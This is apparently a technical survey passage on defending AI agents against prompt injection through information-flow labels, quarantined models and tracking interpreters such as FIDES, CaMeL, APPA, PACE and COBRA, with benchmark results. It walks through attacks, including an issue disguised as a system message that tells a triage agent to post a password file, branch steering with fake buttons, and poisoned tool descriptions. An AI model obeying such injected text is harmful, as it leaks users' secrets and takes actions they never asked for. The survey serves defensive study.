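A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a true/false answer carries at most one bit and a choice among four carries at most two. A policy can therefore let an action depend on an untrusted true/false answer while rejecting untrusted free text. Security researchers would call this a limited endorsement. An attacker who controls an email can still turn a "false" into a "true" and cause an unwanted calendar entry, but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction.

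The type label does not record how many answers the planning model has read. The join of two true/false labels is still a true/false label, although two answers carry two bits. After twenty true/false questions, an attacker who controls every answer could choose among about a million combinations. This matters only if the planning model would act very differently depending on the answers, but a cautious policy would limit the number of questions as well as the type of each answer.

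### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and averaged their results over five runs. Their attacks used the version of AgentDojo's standard injection text in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner using GPT-4o, and 21 against FIDES. Hiding data in variables didn't stop those 21, because nothing prevented the planning model from inspecting an untrusted variable and obeying what it found. With checks on, no attack that broke the policy succeeded against either planner. The checks provide the security, and hiding data lets the agent get more done while they are on.

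The next table gives the share of user tasks each planner completed without an attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, checks off | 61% | 78% |
| Basic, checks on | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 61% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES lowers utility by only 6.3 points with checks off, but that figure is for o1, and the drop with GPT-4o was 23.7 points. These figures measure how much the variables confuse the model, not how much utility is lost to security. A developer choosing between an unprotected agent and a protected one would compare the first row of the table with the last, which shows a drop from 84% to 61% even with o1.

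Much of the drop comes from the tasks. In the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of the tasks are data dependent. Several ask the agent to read a bill or a letter and do what it says, which is what an integrity rule is meant to prevent. Other failures came from the models. GPT-4o mixed up variable names, and in one Slack task it listed all the channels unnecessarily, which made its context untrusted. In the travel setting, the basic planner did better than FIDES with both models because many of the tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data only made the work harder.

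A few of the successes were accidental. In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The model could see the transaction amounts, but the descriptions were hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The change broke no rule because the model had read only trusted data.

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This favours FIDES, because a real developer doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be. The version they tested also left out constrained decoding, which most AgentDojo tasks don't need, so the results don't show how well typed answers work.

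For consequential tools such as `send_money`, the tested policy checked only whether the decision to make the call was trusted and ignored the labels on the arguments. Under that policy, an agent could pay an account number taken from a tampered document, provided the planning model never read the document. The CaMeL paper identified the same weakness in the dual LLM pattern. FIDES can fix it by checking the arguments too, but more tasks would then fail, and the 61% does not account for those additional failures.

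Costa and colleagues corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand. The benchmark's own code still counted three attacks on FIDES as successful with its checks on. The code sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent only requests a forbidden call, even if the wrapper blocks it. In other cases, the attacker's goal was something the policy allows, such as adding a calendar entry with no participants or getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer. FIDES doesn't prevent such recommendations, but it labels them as untrusted, and the user's software could show the label.

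### The version in Microsoft Agent Framework

A developer adds FIDES to an Agent Framework agent by attaching one object, `SecureAgentConfig`. According to Microsoft's documentation, this installs two pieces of middleware, code that the framework runs around every tool call. After each call, one piece labels the result, moves untrusted content into a variable store if hiding is on, and updates the context label. The other enforces policy by comparing the context label with the tool's settings, described in the previous section, before each call.

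The object also gives the planning model tools for querying a quarantined model and inspecting variables, and instructions for using them. The quarantined model answers a single question and has no tools. The developer chooses this model, and Microsoft suggests a cheap one.

Developers can run the policy checks in three modes:

| Mode | What happens when a call breaks a rule | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
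| Dry run | The call goes ahead | Trying out a configuration |
| Block | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives an error | Production |
| Approval | The user sees the tool's name and the label that caused the problem, and decides | Interactive use and testing |

Microsoft recommends starting with a dry run when adding FIDES to an existing agent. The developer reads the audit log to see which calls the wrapper would have blocked, adjusts the labels, and turns on enforcement once false alarms are rare enough. The log only approximates what would happen under enforcement, because an agent may try another route when a call is blocked, and a dry run blocks no calls. The policy checks also don't protect the agent during the dry run.

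Approval mode brings back some of the user fatigue that labels were meant to reduce. Microsoft calls the current approvals coarse because they don't show the user all the labels behind a decision.

Microsoft's documentation and announcement describe the check differently, and the difference matters when hiding is on. According to the documentation, the check is a comparison with the context label. In one passage of the announcement, Microsoft says that a file-writing tool with the strict setting won't run if either of its arguments comes from an untrusted source. If only the context label counts, a planning model with a clean context could pass a hidden, untrusted variable to that tool, and the check would allow the call. Developers should test this case before relying on hiding.

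### An attack on an issue-triage agent

Both of Microsoft's accounts work through the same example, an agent that sorts the issues people post on a code repository. The agent can read issues, post public comments, read files to quote relevant source code, and write files to fix obvious typos. An attacker posts what looks like an ordinary report of a failed build. In the last paragraph, which is made to look like a system message, the attacker tells the agent to open the file that holds the project's passwords and post its contents as a reply.

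The developer has given two of the tools limits. The comment tool refuses to run if the context is more confidential than public, and the file-writing tool refuses to run if the context is untrusted. With hiding turned off, the attack goes like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the issue | Allowed | Untrusted, public |
| 2 | Follows the hidden instruction and opens the password file | Allowed | Untrusted, private |
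| 3 | Tries to post the passwords in a comment | Refused, or referred to the user | Untrusted, private |

The planning model follows the instructions in the attacker's hidden paragraph, but the passwords are not leaked. If the paragraph had instead asked the agent to overwrite a configuration file, the wrapper would have blocked that call because the context was untrusted.

The announcement at one point attributes the refusal in step 3 to the untrusted label, but according to its own trace, the cause is the private label that the context acquired in step 2. If the trace is right, the agent could still post a comment after reading only the issue, and a stranger could decide what the comment said. To prevent its agent from posting spam or false advice, a project would have to make the comment tool refuse untrusted contexts too. The agent would then need approval to reply to any issue it had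 read in full.

The example also stops the agent from commenting without approval once it has opened any source file, even a public one, because the file reader marks every file as private. The agent is supposed to quote source files in its comments, so this restriction blocks useful work. The developer could fix this by having the file reader label each file according to who can already see it, much as the issue reader does for each repository.

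With hiding on, which is the default, the wrapper moves the text of the issue into the variable store as soon as it arrives. The planning model receives only a reference and a label. To get a summary of the issue, it calls the quarantined model. The quarantined model may follow the attacker's instructions and write a request to open the password file, but it has no tools, so the request is only text in another untrusted variable. The policy checks still apply in case the planning model does something unsafe anyway.

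The documentation is less clear about what happens to the summary. It describes the quarantined model's answer as returning to the variable store, but also as something the planning model can reason over. If the planning model reads the summary, it could see part of the attacker's instruction, so the wrapper should treat the context as untrusted. Hiding also requires a second model call and leaves the agent to work from summaries. Microsoft suggests turning hiding off if the developer doesn't mind the model seeing an attack as long as it can't act on it.

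### The version in GitHub Copilot CLI

The version in Copilot CLI is simpler and less complete. Users turn it on with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. Copilot CLI then keeps a context label, updates it after each tool result, and attaches it to each tool call, according to Microsoft's article on adding the checks to real products. It has built-in policies for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server and asks the user when a call breaks one of them.

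Microsoft says the feature does not yet cover all tools and doesn't support other MCP servers. This is a serious gap in a coding agent, which can usually run shell commands and reach the network in several ways. An agent that is blocked from posting a secret in a GitHub comment might still leak it through a tool with no policy. For now, the setting protects against attacks like the one on GitHub's server described earlier, but it doesn't protect the whole agent.

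### Keeping labels from spreading

Hiding helps only while the planning model can do without the hidden text. Several later systems try to rescue runs in which it can't.

One approach is to remove the parts of the conversation that don't matter for the next step. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the relevant parts using either a second language model that reads the conversation or a small neural network that estimates relevance from attention scores. These scores measure how strongly each part of the input affects a model's output. RTBAS masks everything else before the agent produces its next call, so the call takes only the labels of what remains. If a call with those labels would break a policy, the system asks the user.

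Because the model can't see the masked text, a wrong guess about relevance should mostly reduce usefulness, not security. If the screener masks something the task needs, the agent may do worse. If it keeps an injected instruction, the untrusted label stays and the policy still applies. The guesses are far from perfect. On one measure of attention, 14% of the relevant material for GPT-4o agents and 44% for Claude agents scored below a threshold that most irrelevant material also fell below. Even so, Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every targeted attack on AgentDojo that violated the policy, with about a 2% loss of utility under attack. These results date from early 2025 and used the models of that time.

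Another approach is to tell the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking the rules. Costa and colleagues suggested this in 2025, and several of them have since worked on a system called Prudentia that uses this approach. According to *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), Prudentia shows the agent the labels and policies and lets it choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person for approval.

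### Recovering from a refusal

APPA examines what could make a blocked call acceptable. Kravchenko and colleagues first prove that if the label caused the refusal, the agent cannot fix the problem by reading more, because each new item can only shrink the set of permitted readers or lower the level of trust.

When APPA refuses a call, it searches the registered alternatives and gives the agent a list of the ones that would work. Apart from accepting a more restrictive label, there are four kinds:

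- **A missing earlier step.** Some rules require one action before another. In one test task, the agent has to log a legal clearance before it emails contract terms to a client.
- **Approval for a single call.** A person, a fixed rule or another model approves the exact call, including its arguments. The approval works once and leaves the labels as they were, so the agent can't reuse it for a different message.
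- **A cleaned-up version of the data.** A program that the administrator has approved might, for instance, remove personal details from a staff record and give the result a less restrictive label.
- **A separate branch.** The agent makes a copy of itself to read the restrictive data, and the original never sees it.

The copy, or child, starts with its parent's conversation and context label. Unlike Microsoft's quarantined model, it can use tools and work through several steps. Before the child reads anything risky, the parent fixes a format for the answer. The answer may contain true/false values, numbers within set limits and choices from fixed lists, but no free text. For example, a support agent that needs information from a public web page could ask its child for a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. After the child answers, APPA discards the child's conversation.

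An attacker who has taken over the child can still return a false answer in the right format, such as a low severity for an urgent problem. Kravchenko and colleagues let the administrator decide whether the parent should treat such answers as trusted, as FIDES does with typed labels. Discarding the child's conversation, as APPA does, also doesn't undo anything the child did in the outside world, such as sending a message.

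APPA also changes the timing of the check, because a single tool may both read and send data. One of the test tools reads a confidential financial document and emails it to a lawyer outside the company in the same call. A wrapper that checks only the labels from before the call would let it run, because no secret data has been read yet. Before the call runs, APPA works out what the label would be after the tool had read the document, and checks that label. It checks again when the result arrives, in case the tool returned something more sensitive than its declaration allowed for.

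A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers can do both checks without changing the agent. Branches need more than a gateway, because the software has to control what each copy of the model sees.

### How well recovery works

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and 20 office tasks of their own, called Bench-Corp. In half the runs they told the model to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in data, so that a well-behaved model wouldn't hide weaknesses in the defence. They used code to check the outcomes, based on what the agent had sent or changed.

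No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's full protection. The protected agents completed 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks and 64% to 77% of the AgentThreatBench tasks. Unprotected agents with ordinary instructions completed 83% to 92% of the AgentThreatBench tasks, so protection lowered completion there by 14 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

A further test with GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp measured how much the recovery routes contribute to utility. The full system completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. As in the FIDES tests, simple refusal was enough for security, and the added mechanisms let the agent complete more tasks. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Bench-Corp tasks to exercise APPA's own features, so ordinary office work might benefit less.

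They also ran the FIDES version in Agent Framework on the same tasks, which gives newer figures than the 2025 paper. On Bench-Corp, FIDES agents completed only 36% to 46% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of the runs. On AgentThreatBench, attacks succeeded in at most 3% of runs with ordinary instructions, but in 5% to 31% when the model was told to follow whatever it read.

The details suggest that most of this comes from the policies rather than the algorithm. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and say that these did not express many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a record only to a particular person or sending something only once. On AgentThreatBench, their policy for the version without hiding left the route from poisoned memory to the user unchecked, and all of that version's failures in the harsher runs came through this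 route. In a separate check, FIDES blocked all 60 deliveries, including 30 to people who were allowed to receive the record. The policies did not tie each record to its own readers, and Agent Framework's three confidentiality levels cannot name individual people. The figures therefore show how badly an installation can perform when its rules don't fit the work, but they don't show that one algorithm is better than the other.

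### Checking each argument and the user's request

FIDES treats everything in the context as a possible influence on the next call. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to be more exact in *PACE*, which keeps a graph of where each value came from and which calls used it. When the agent requests a call, PACE compares each argument with the values it has already recorded. If an argument matches one, PACE links it to that value and its history; otherwise, it treats the argument as new.

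PACE then runs two checks. The first looks for a path in the graph from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, and for the minimum cut that would break it. This usually means blocking the call. The second compares the call's effects with permissions that PACE derives from the user's request. Li and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, which are closer to the older meaning of the word than to CaMeL's tags because they grant authority and nothing the model writes can create or widen them.

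PACE needs the second check because the first can object to calls that the user asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to Bob, and someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to an outsider too. Both messages contain untrusted text, so the first check would object to both, even though the user requested the one to Bob. The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested can restore a blocked call if the second check approves it. Their formal proof that no harmful path remains does not cover restored calls, so it applies to a stricter version than the one they tested.

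Matching values is also less safe than a context label in one respect. PACE can recognise a secret that the agent has copied or encoded in certain standard ways, but not one it has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces, and language models paraphrase often. A context label covers these cases because it applies to whatever the model writes next.

In return, PACE can defend against malicious tool descriptions, whereas FIDES treats descriptions as trusted. PACE treats text from descriptions as untrusted and takes permissions only from the user. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned descriptions from real MCP servers, the most effective type of attack succeeded between 33% and 87% of the time against unprotected agents, depending on the model. With PACE, the figure was at most 2.7%.

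Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. They compared its attack success rates with those of other defences in 79 combinations of model and attack type. PACE had the lowest rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, utility fell by no more than three percentage points. But in a closer study of 1,167 cases with Qwen, utility fell from 67% to 33% on the cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks.

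The same study shows what each check contributes. These are its results for 198 AgentDojo cases:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% |

Used alone, the path check, which is based on where the data has been, stopped nearly all useful work, as a strict context label does. The permission check, which is based on what the user asked for, did about as well alone as the complete system, so it was the more useful of the two, at least in these cases.

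Li and colleagues also tested PACE against an adaptive attacker, which the AgentDojo tests of FIDES did not include. A language model had up to 50 attempts per case and rewrote the injected text using feedback from the failed ones. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. In all 30 cases, the attacker's call was outside the user's permissions, as it was in 375 (60%) of the 629 AgentDojo cases that Li and colleagues examined. The adaptive test did not cover the other 40%, in which the permission check alone would have let the attacker's call through.

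Their FIDES results need the same caution as those in the APPA tests. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attacks that hide instructions in web addresses succeeded 24% to 40% of the time against FIDES, but at most 14% with no defence. A check that only blocks calls shouldn't make an agent easier to attack. Most likely, moving FIDES to a benchmark it wasn't built for changed the agent's behaviour without adding a policy that covered the attack.

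The two 2026 papers also contradict each other about how vulnerable current models are. Li and colleagues report that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.6 Luna at least 99% of the time. Kravchenko and colleagues tried the same model in 160 runs of AgentDojo's Workspace setting and another 60 with five kinds of attack. No attack succeeded, so they left AgentDojo out of their main tests. Differences in settings may explain some of the gap, but neither paper gives enough detail to explain all of it. The figure from Li and colleagues is more surprising, because attack success rates for older models in AgentDojo's published results are mostly far below 99%. Their comparisons between defences may still hold, since every defence ran in the same setup, but the size of the improvement over an unprotected agent is doubtful until someone reproduces it.

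## Running generated code in an interpreter that tracks every value

When a model writes a program to call its tools, ordinary code carries the data from one tool to the next, and an interpreter can record exactly which values went into each result. A wrapper can label the text that goes into a model and the call that comes out, but it has no record of how the model used that text to produce the call. Wrappers such as FIDES and PACE therefore have to assume or infer which data influenced each call.

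Many agents already write programs, mostly to save time and money. The interpreters that run these programs restrict what the code can access, but they don't track labels on values.

### Code execution without labels

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that must download a sales meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript as the result of the first call, then copies it out as an argument to the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. If the model writes a short program instead, the transcript passes from one tool to the other inside the execution environment, and the model never has to read it.

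LangChain added an interpreter of this kind to Deep Agents, its library for building agents, in May 2026. Lovell (2026), in *Give Your Agents an Interpreter*, describes how it works:

1. The model writes a program and passes it to a tool called `eval`.
2. QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, runs the program.
3. When the program calls a tool on the developer's list, the host (the ordinary software outside the interpreter) makes the real call and passes the result back.
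4. The value of the program's last expression goes into the model's context. Other values stay in the interpreter, where later programs can use them.

In LangChain's early tests, this reduced token use by up to 35% on some tasks. By default, the program can't open files, reach the network or run shell commands. It can start any subagents the developer has configured, unless the developer turns this off.

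The software company Pydantic takes the same approach with Monty, a Python interpreter written from scratch. Monty starts with no access, and the developer adds functions one at a time, whereas sandboxes are usually built by starting with a complete computer and removing access until it seems safe. In the example from Pydantic's *Monty*, a model works out how long a chocolate bar could power a lightbulb. The model's program calls a `nutrition` function, which runs on the host, and only the calorie count enters the interpreter.

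Like other sandboxes, these interpreters don't control what a program does with the access it has. If a developer provides functions for reading a mailbox and sending email, either interpreter would run a program that emails the whole mailbox to a stranger. Pydantic's *Security Model* guarantees that code running in Monty can reach only what the developer provides, but not that the provided functions are safe. Pydantic advises developers to check the arguments inside each function. But the function that sends email receives the address as plain text, with no record of whether it came from the user's request or from a stranger's message.

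The interpreters also don't separate planning from untrusted data. In Deep Agents, the model can write a program, read its result and then write another. If the result includes untrusted text, that text can influence the second program. Keeping intermediate values out of the model's context makes this less likely, but the model chooses what each program returns, and that can include untrusted text.

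Adding an interpreter can weaken the checks an agent already has. LangChain warns that tool calls from inside the interpreter bypass the normal route, so a setting that makes the agent ask for approval before using a tool has no effect on them. The optional file functions bypass the agent's file permissions too. A developer who has installed a wrapper like FIDES should check whether it covers calls made from code. Even if it does, the wrapper has no labels for values that the program computed, so it would have to give every argument the combined label of everything the program had read.

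### How CaMeL runs a program

CaMeL replaces the ordinary interpreter with a tracking interpreter. Its planning model writes the whole program before any tool runs, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes in a restricted version of Python because models already know Python well. According to Willison, the interpreter uses Python's own parser to turn the program into a syntax tree and then evaluates the tree one node at a time. This lets it update the tags at every step.

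*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter keeps a tag for each value, recording its sources and permitted readers, and a graph of which values depend on which others. A policy is an ordinary Python function that takes the requested tool call, the arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

Willison gives a short program that CaMeL might produce when a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. It has three statements:

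1. `email = get_last_email()` fetches the message. The policy for this tool always allows the call. The interpreter stores the message in `email` and records that it came from the mailbox, where strangers can write. The planning model doesn't receive it.
2. `address = query_quarantined_llm(...)` asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in the message. The program also specifies `output_schema=EmailStr`, which means that the answer must have the form of an email address. An injected instruction can't come back as a paragraph of text, but an attacker's address has the right form too. The interpreter records that `address` depends on `email`, so it is also untrusted.
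3. `send_email(...)` sends the reminder. The planning model wrote the subject and body itself, so both are trusted. The recipient is `address`, and the policy requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one that the user's policies already trust, the email goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

Only the address violates the policy. If the program then created a calendar entry with a title from the user's request, the stranger's email wouldn't affect that call. FIDES can do something similar by hiding the email in a variable, but its planning model can only pass hidden text on unless it uses a quarantined model. A CaMeL program can sort, filter or add up values that the planning model never reads, and each result keeps its own tag.

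This arrangement also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planning model receives the user's request but none of the tool results. Willison notes that the quarantined model could be a smaller one running on the user's own computer, since its job is easier.

CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects the affected computer, a step that requires another team's approval. If the planning model left out the approval, CaMeL would carry out the whole investigation before refusing to disconnect the computer.

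### Choosing a branch

Most useful programs contain conditions, which often depend on untrusted data. For example, an agent might pay an invoice if a document marks it as approved, and otherwise ask the user. An attacker who can edit the document can then decide which happens.

An attacker who controls what a tool returns may be able to choose which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new one. The planning model finishes the program before any untrusted data arrives, and the interpreter executes only the calls written in that program. It treats whatever a tool returns as a value, never as new code. Peters-Gill and colleagues express this by defining a plan as a program that determines the sequence of tool calls from the values the tools return. A program with ten independent yes/no conditions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. An attacker who controlled all ten answers could choose any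 of these paths, but every path would consist of calls that the planning model wrote.

How much this protects the user depends on the program. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on an AgentDojo task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any tool call. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policies turned off.

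Conditions can also leak secrets. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that emails an outsider only if an account balance is above some threshold. This is an implicit flow, since the email's arrival alone reveals that the balance is above the threshold. To catch it, CaMeL keeps a label for the program's current position, traditionally called the program-counter label. Inside the branch, this label includes the condition's label, so CaMeL treats the email as depending on the secret balance, and the policy blocks it. Even so, Garby and colleagues found some implicit flows that CaMeL misses.

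### Branch steering

Conditions become a much larger problem when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for these agents. Its planning model can't see the web pages in advance, so it has to write branches for many things that might appear. An attacker can use a fake button, for instance, to make the vision model misread the page and send the agent down a dangerous branch of its own plan. The paper calls this branch steering. The page doesn't have to contain an instruction, so training the model to ignore instructions in data wouldn't prevent the attack.

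In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called STEER-Bench to measure how often branch steering attacks succeed. Its 101 tasks range from bank transfers to changes in a patient's medication. They ran 74 attacks against both an ordinary computer-use agent and CaMeL-NOVA. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against the ordinary agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection against them.

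The result applies to agents that act by clicking. A policy can't distinguish a click that opens a preview from one that submits a payment, because neither has a meaningful name or arguments. A call to `send_money` has both, and Zingrillo and colleagues accept that CaMeL and FIDES can restrict such calls as tightly as their own system does if someone writes the right policies. The 87.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often branch steering would work against CaMeL with ordinary tools and good policies.

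The COBRA system avoids the problem with clicks by checking the web requests they produce. Before the agent visits any page, a trusted model call limits which sites and tools each branch of the plan may use and which values it may send. For example, a branch for reading a loan application would not be allowed to send the request that approves the loan. If an action depends on a condition that only untrusted data can establish, COBRA asks the user about it before finalizing the plan.

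On STEER-Bench, none of the 199 attack runs succeeded against the full COBRA system, which had 97% benign utility. With the relevant protection turned off, 174 succeeded. The team designed STEER-Bench around COBRA's protections, so COBRA's results on other people's benchmarks are better evidence. On four of those, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

COBRA still doesn't check whether a branch condition is true. If the user authorised either of two outcomes, an attacker may be able to choose between them. COBRA also needs an approved description of each site's operations to restrict individual requests. Without one, it can only limit which sites the agent contacts.

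### What the tools have to supply

In the ordinary agent loop, the model receives each tool's result before it generates the next step. A model that writes the whole program in advance has no results to work from, so each tool needs a return schema that describes the fields in its results and their types. To write `email.sender`, for example, the model needs a schema that lists a `sender` field. If a tool returns only free text, the program has to call a quarantined model to extract each value.

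The interpreter must also call each tool as a function and tag the result. An MCP tool needs an adapter for this, and the tags must come from the server or from one of the gateways described earlier.

The Python subset also limits what programs can do. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't accept arbitrary `while` loops. Every language feature needs a rule for passing on tags, so each added feature could introduce leaks. A program also can't simply import an ordinary Python library, because the library's code would run outside the interpreter and lose the tags.

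Finally, someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers listing this among the system's limitations. He adds that he finds it hard to think through such policies himself, even after two decades of work on application security.

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that the schemas can take a lot of work. They wanted agents to write complete programs for four websites from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The code-hosting site offered 1,028 operations but didn't document what they returned. The shop's documentation listed product options as optional, but adding clothes to the cart failed without a size and colour. The forum offered only 16 operations, enough for a third of its tasks.

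Chow and colleagues therefore wrote an interface for each site by hand. It specifies each operation's input and output types, what must be true before the call, what the call changes and which errors it can return. Where a site had no suitable operation, they wrote a script that carries out the action in a browser and presented it to the agent as an ordinary function.

### Web agents that write the program first

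Chow and colleagues' agent, Baya, uses these interfaces. A coding model with no access to the live site writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, the coding model receives an error message and can revise the program, up to three times. The message may contain only diagnostics from the trusted interface, such as the name of a missing field, because content from the site could let an attacker influence the next version.

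Baya does not label its data. It prevents web pages from adding actions to the program, but a dishonest seller could still trick it into buying a counterfeit. Chow and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation from their security goals.

The evaluation compared Baya with agents that choose one action at a time on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, a corrected version of the WebArena benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

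| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 81.9% | 78.5% | 72.8% |
| One action at a time, browser and site interfaces | 59.0% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| One action at a time, browser only | 52.3% | 50.9% | 62.0% |

Baya averaged 77.8%, compared with 66.7% for the step-by-step agent with the same interface documentation. But the forum tasks account for much of the difference. On the other three sites, Baya completed 364 tasks with Gemini and the step-by-step agent completed 366. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya did worse, completing 335 tasks to the other agent's 363. Baya kept a large lead only with Claude. Writing the program first clearly didn't ruin the agent's usefulness, but the evidence that it makes agents better at web tasks is mixed.

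Chow and colleagues tested Baya's security with 84 attacks from WASP, the web-agent benchmark also used to test PACE. No attack influenced Baya's actions with any of the three models they tried. Attacks influenced the step-by-step agents in 16.2% of cases on average with the site interfaces and 25.5% with the browser alone. Most of these attacks didn't reach their final goal, however. The completion rate was 5.6% for one combination of model, site and agent, and zero for all the others.

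In 616 of 627 runs, the program used ordinary code to search, sort and match website content. No model read that content, so an injected instruction had no model to influence. In the other 11 runs, a model without tools handled jobs such as classifying reviews and returned a value to the program.

The method doesn't work when the user wants the data to determine what happens next, as in a request to read the boss's email and do whatever it says. An earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite found no such tasks in WebArena, but people do ask assistants to do this. Baya is also slower and more expensive than the step-by-step agent with site interfaces, averaging 327 seconds and $0.70 per task compared with 87 seconds and $0.34. Reusing programs for common tasks would lower the average, though people would still have to maintain the interfaces as the sites changed.

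### LLMbda, an interpreter with a proof

The protection a tracking interpreter offers depends on the interpreter being correct. CaMeL's rules for passing on tags exist only as Python code, and the CaMeL paper calls a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues provide one for their own system, LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. They verified its security using the proof checker Lean.

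Every value in LLMbda carries a label. In the simplest version, the label can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. The conversation with the model also has a label, which covers every message the program has sent. If the model replies with code, the interpreter runs it under the conversation's label. Code that a model writes after reading untrusted text therefore can't produce a trusted result on its own.

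In this language, programmers have to create any division between a planning model and a quarantined model themselves. They can use `fork` to make a temporary copy of the conversation and `clear` to empty it. To quarantine an email, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks the model about the email there. It then discards the copy and keeps the answer, which is still labelled untrusted.

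A tool can use `assert` to stop the program if an argument's label is too restrictive. To get past such a check deliberately, a program has to use `endorse`, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. In one example, an agent uses a quarantined conversation to sort an email into one of a few categories, then makes the category the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the program checks that the result is one of the allowed categories and then endorses it. Reviewers can find each such decision by searching the program for `endorse`.

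LLMbda also covers implicit flows through the conversation. Suppose a program checks a secret and, only if it is true, tells the model to remember that x is true. The program later asks the model for x. The answer would reveal the secret even though the program never sent the secret to the model. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the conditional message, because a decision based on a secret must not change a public conversation.

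### What the theorem guarantees

A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities across two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome x in the first and second run. Strict noninterference would require μ and ν to be equal.

The theorem allows one exception: hidden data may affect whether the program finishes. The probabilities can then add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the chance that the program never finishes or that a label check stops it. The theorem requires μ and ν to be compatible, meaning that some third set of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, satisfies

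μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x.

If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise, the chance of not finishing limits how much they can differ:

½ Σₓ |μ(x) − ν(x)| ≤ ½ (p + q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second run don't finish. If these are 2% and 4%, the distance between the two distributions is at most 3 percentage points.

The proof constructs ω with a modified interpreter that skips any computation once its label goes beyond what the observer may see. The modified interpreter never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. It also finishes at least as often as the real interpreter, so its probabilities are at least as high for every outcome.

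The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that generate and run more code, regardless of what the model replies. A second theorem shows that a program can use `endorse` on any amount of untrusted data without weakening the protection of secrets. The interpreter is a Lean program, so the proof applies to the software that calls the model.

The proof doesn't cover real external tools or data sources. Garby and colleagues simulated theirs inside the program, and they describe this as a limitation. The developer also has to label the sources correctly and put the right checks in the tools. An agent connected to live MCP servers would depend on many components that the proof doesn't cover.

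### Results on the banking tasks

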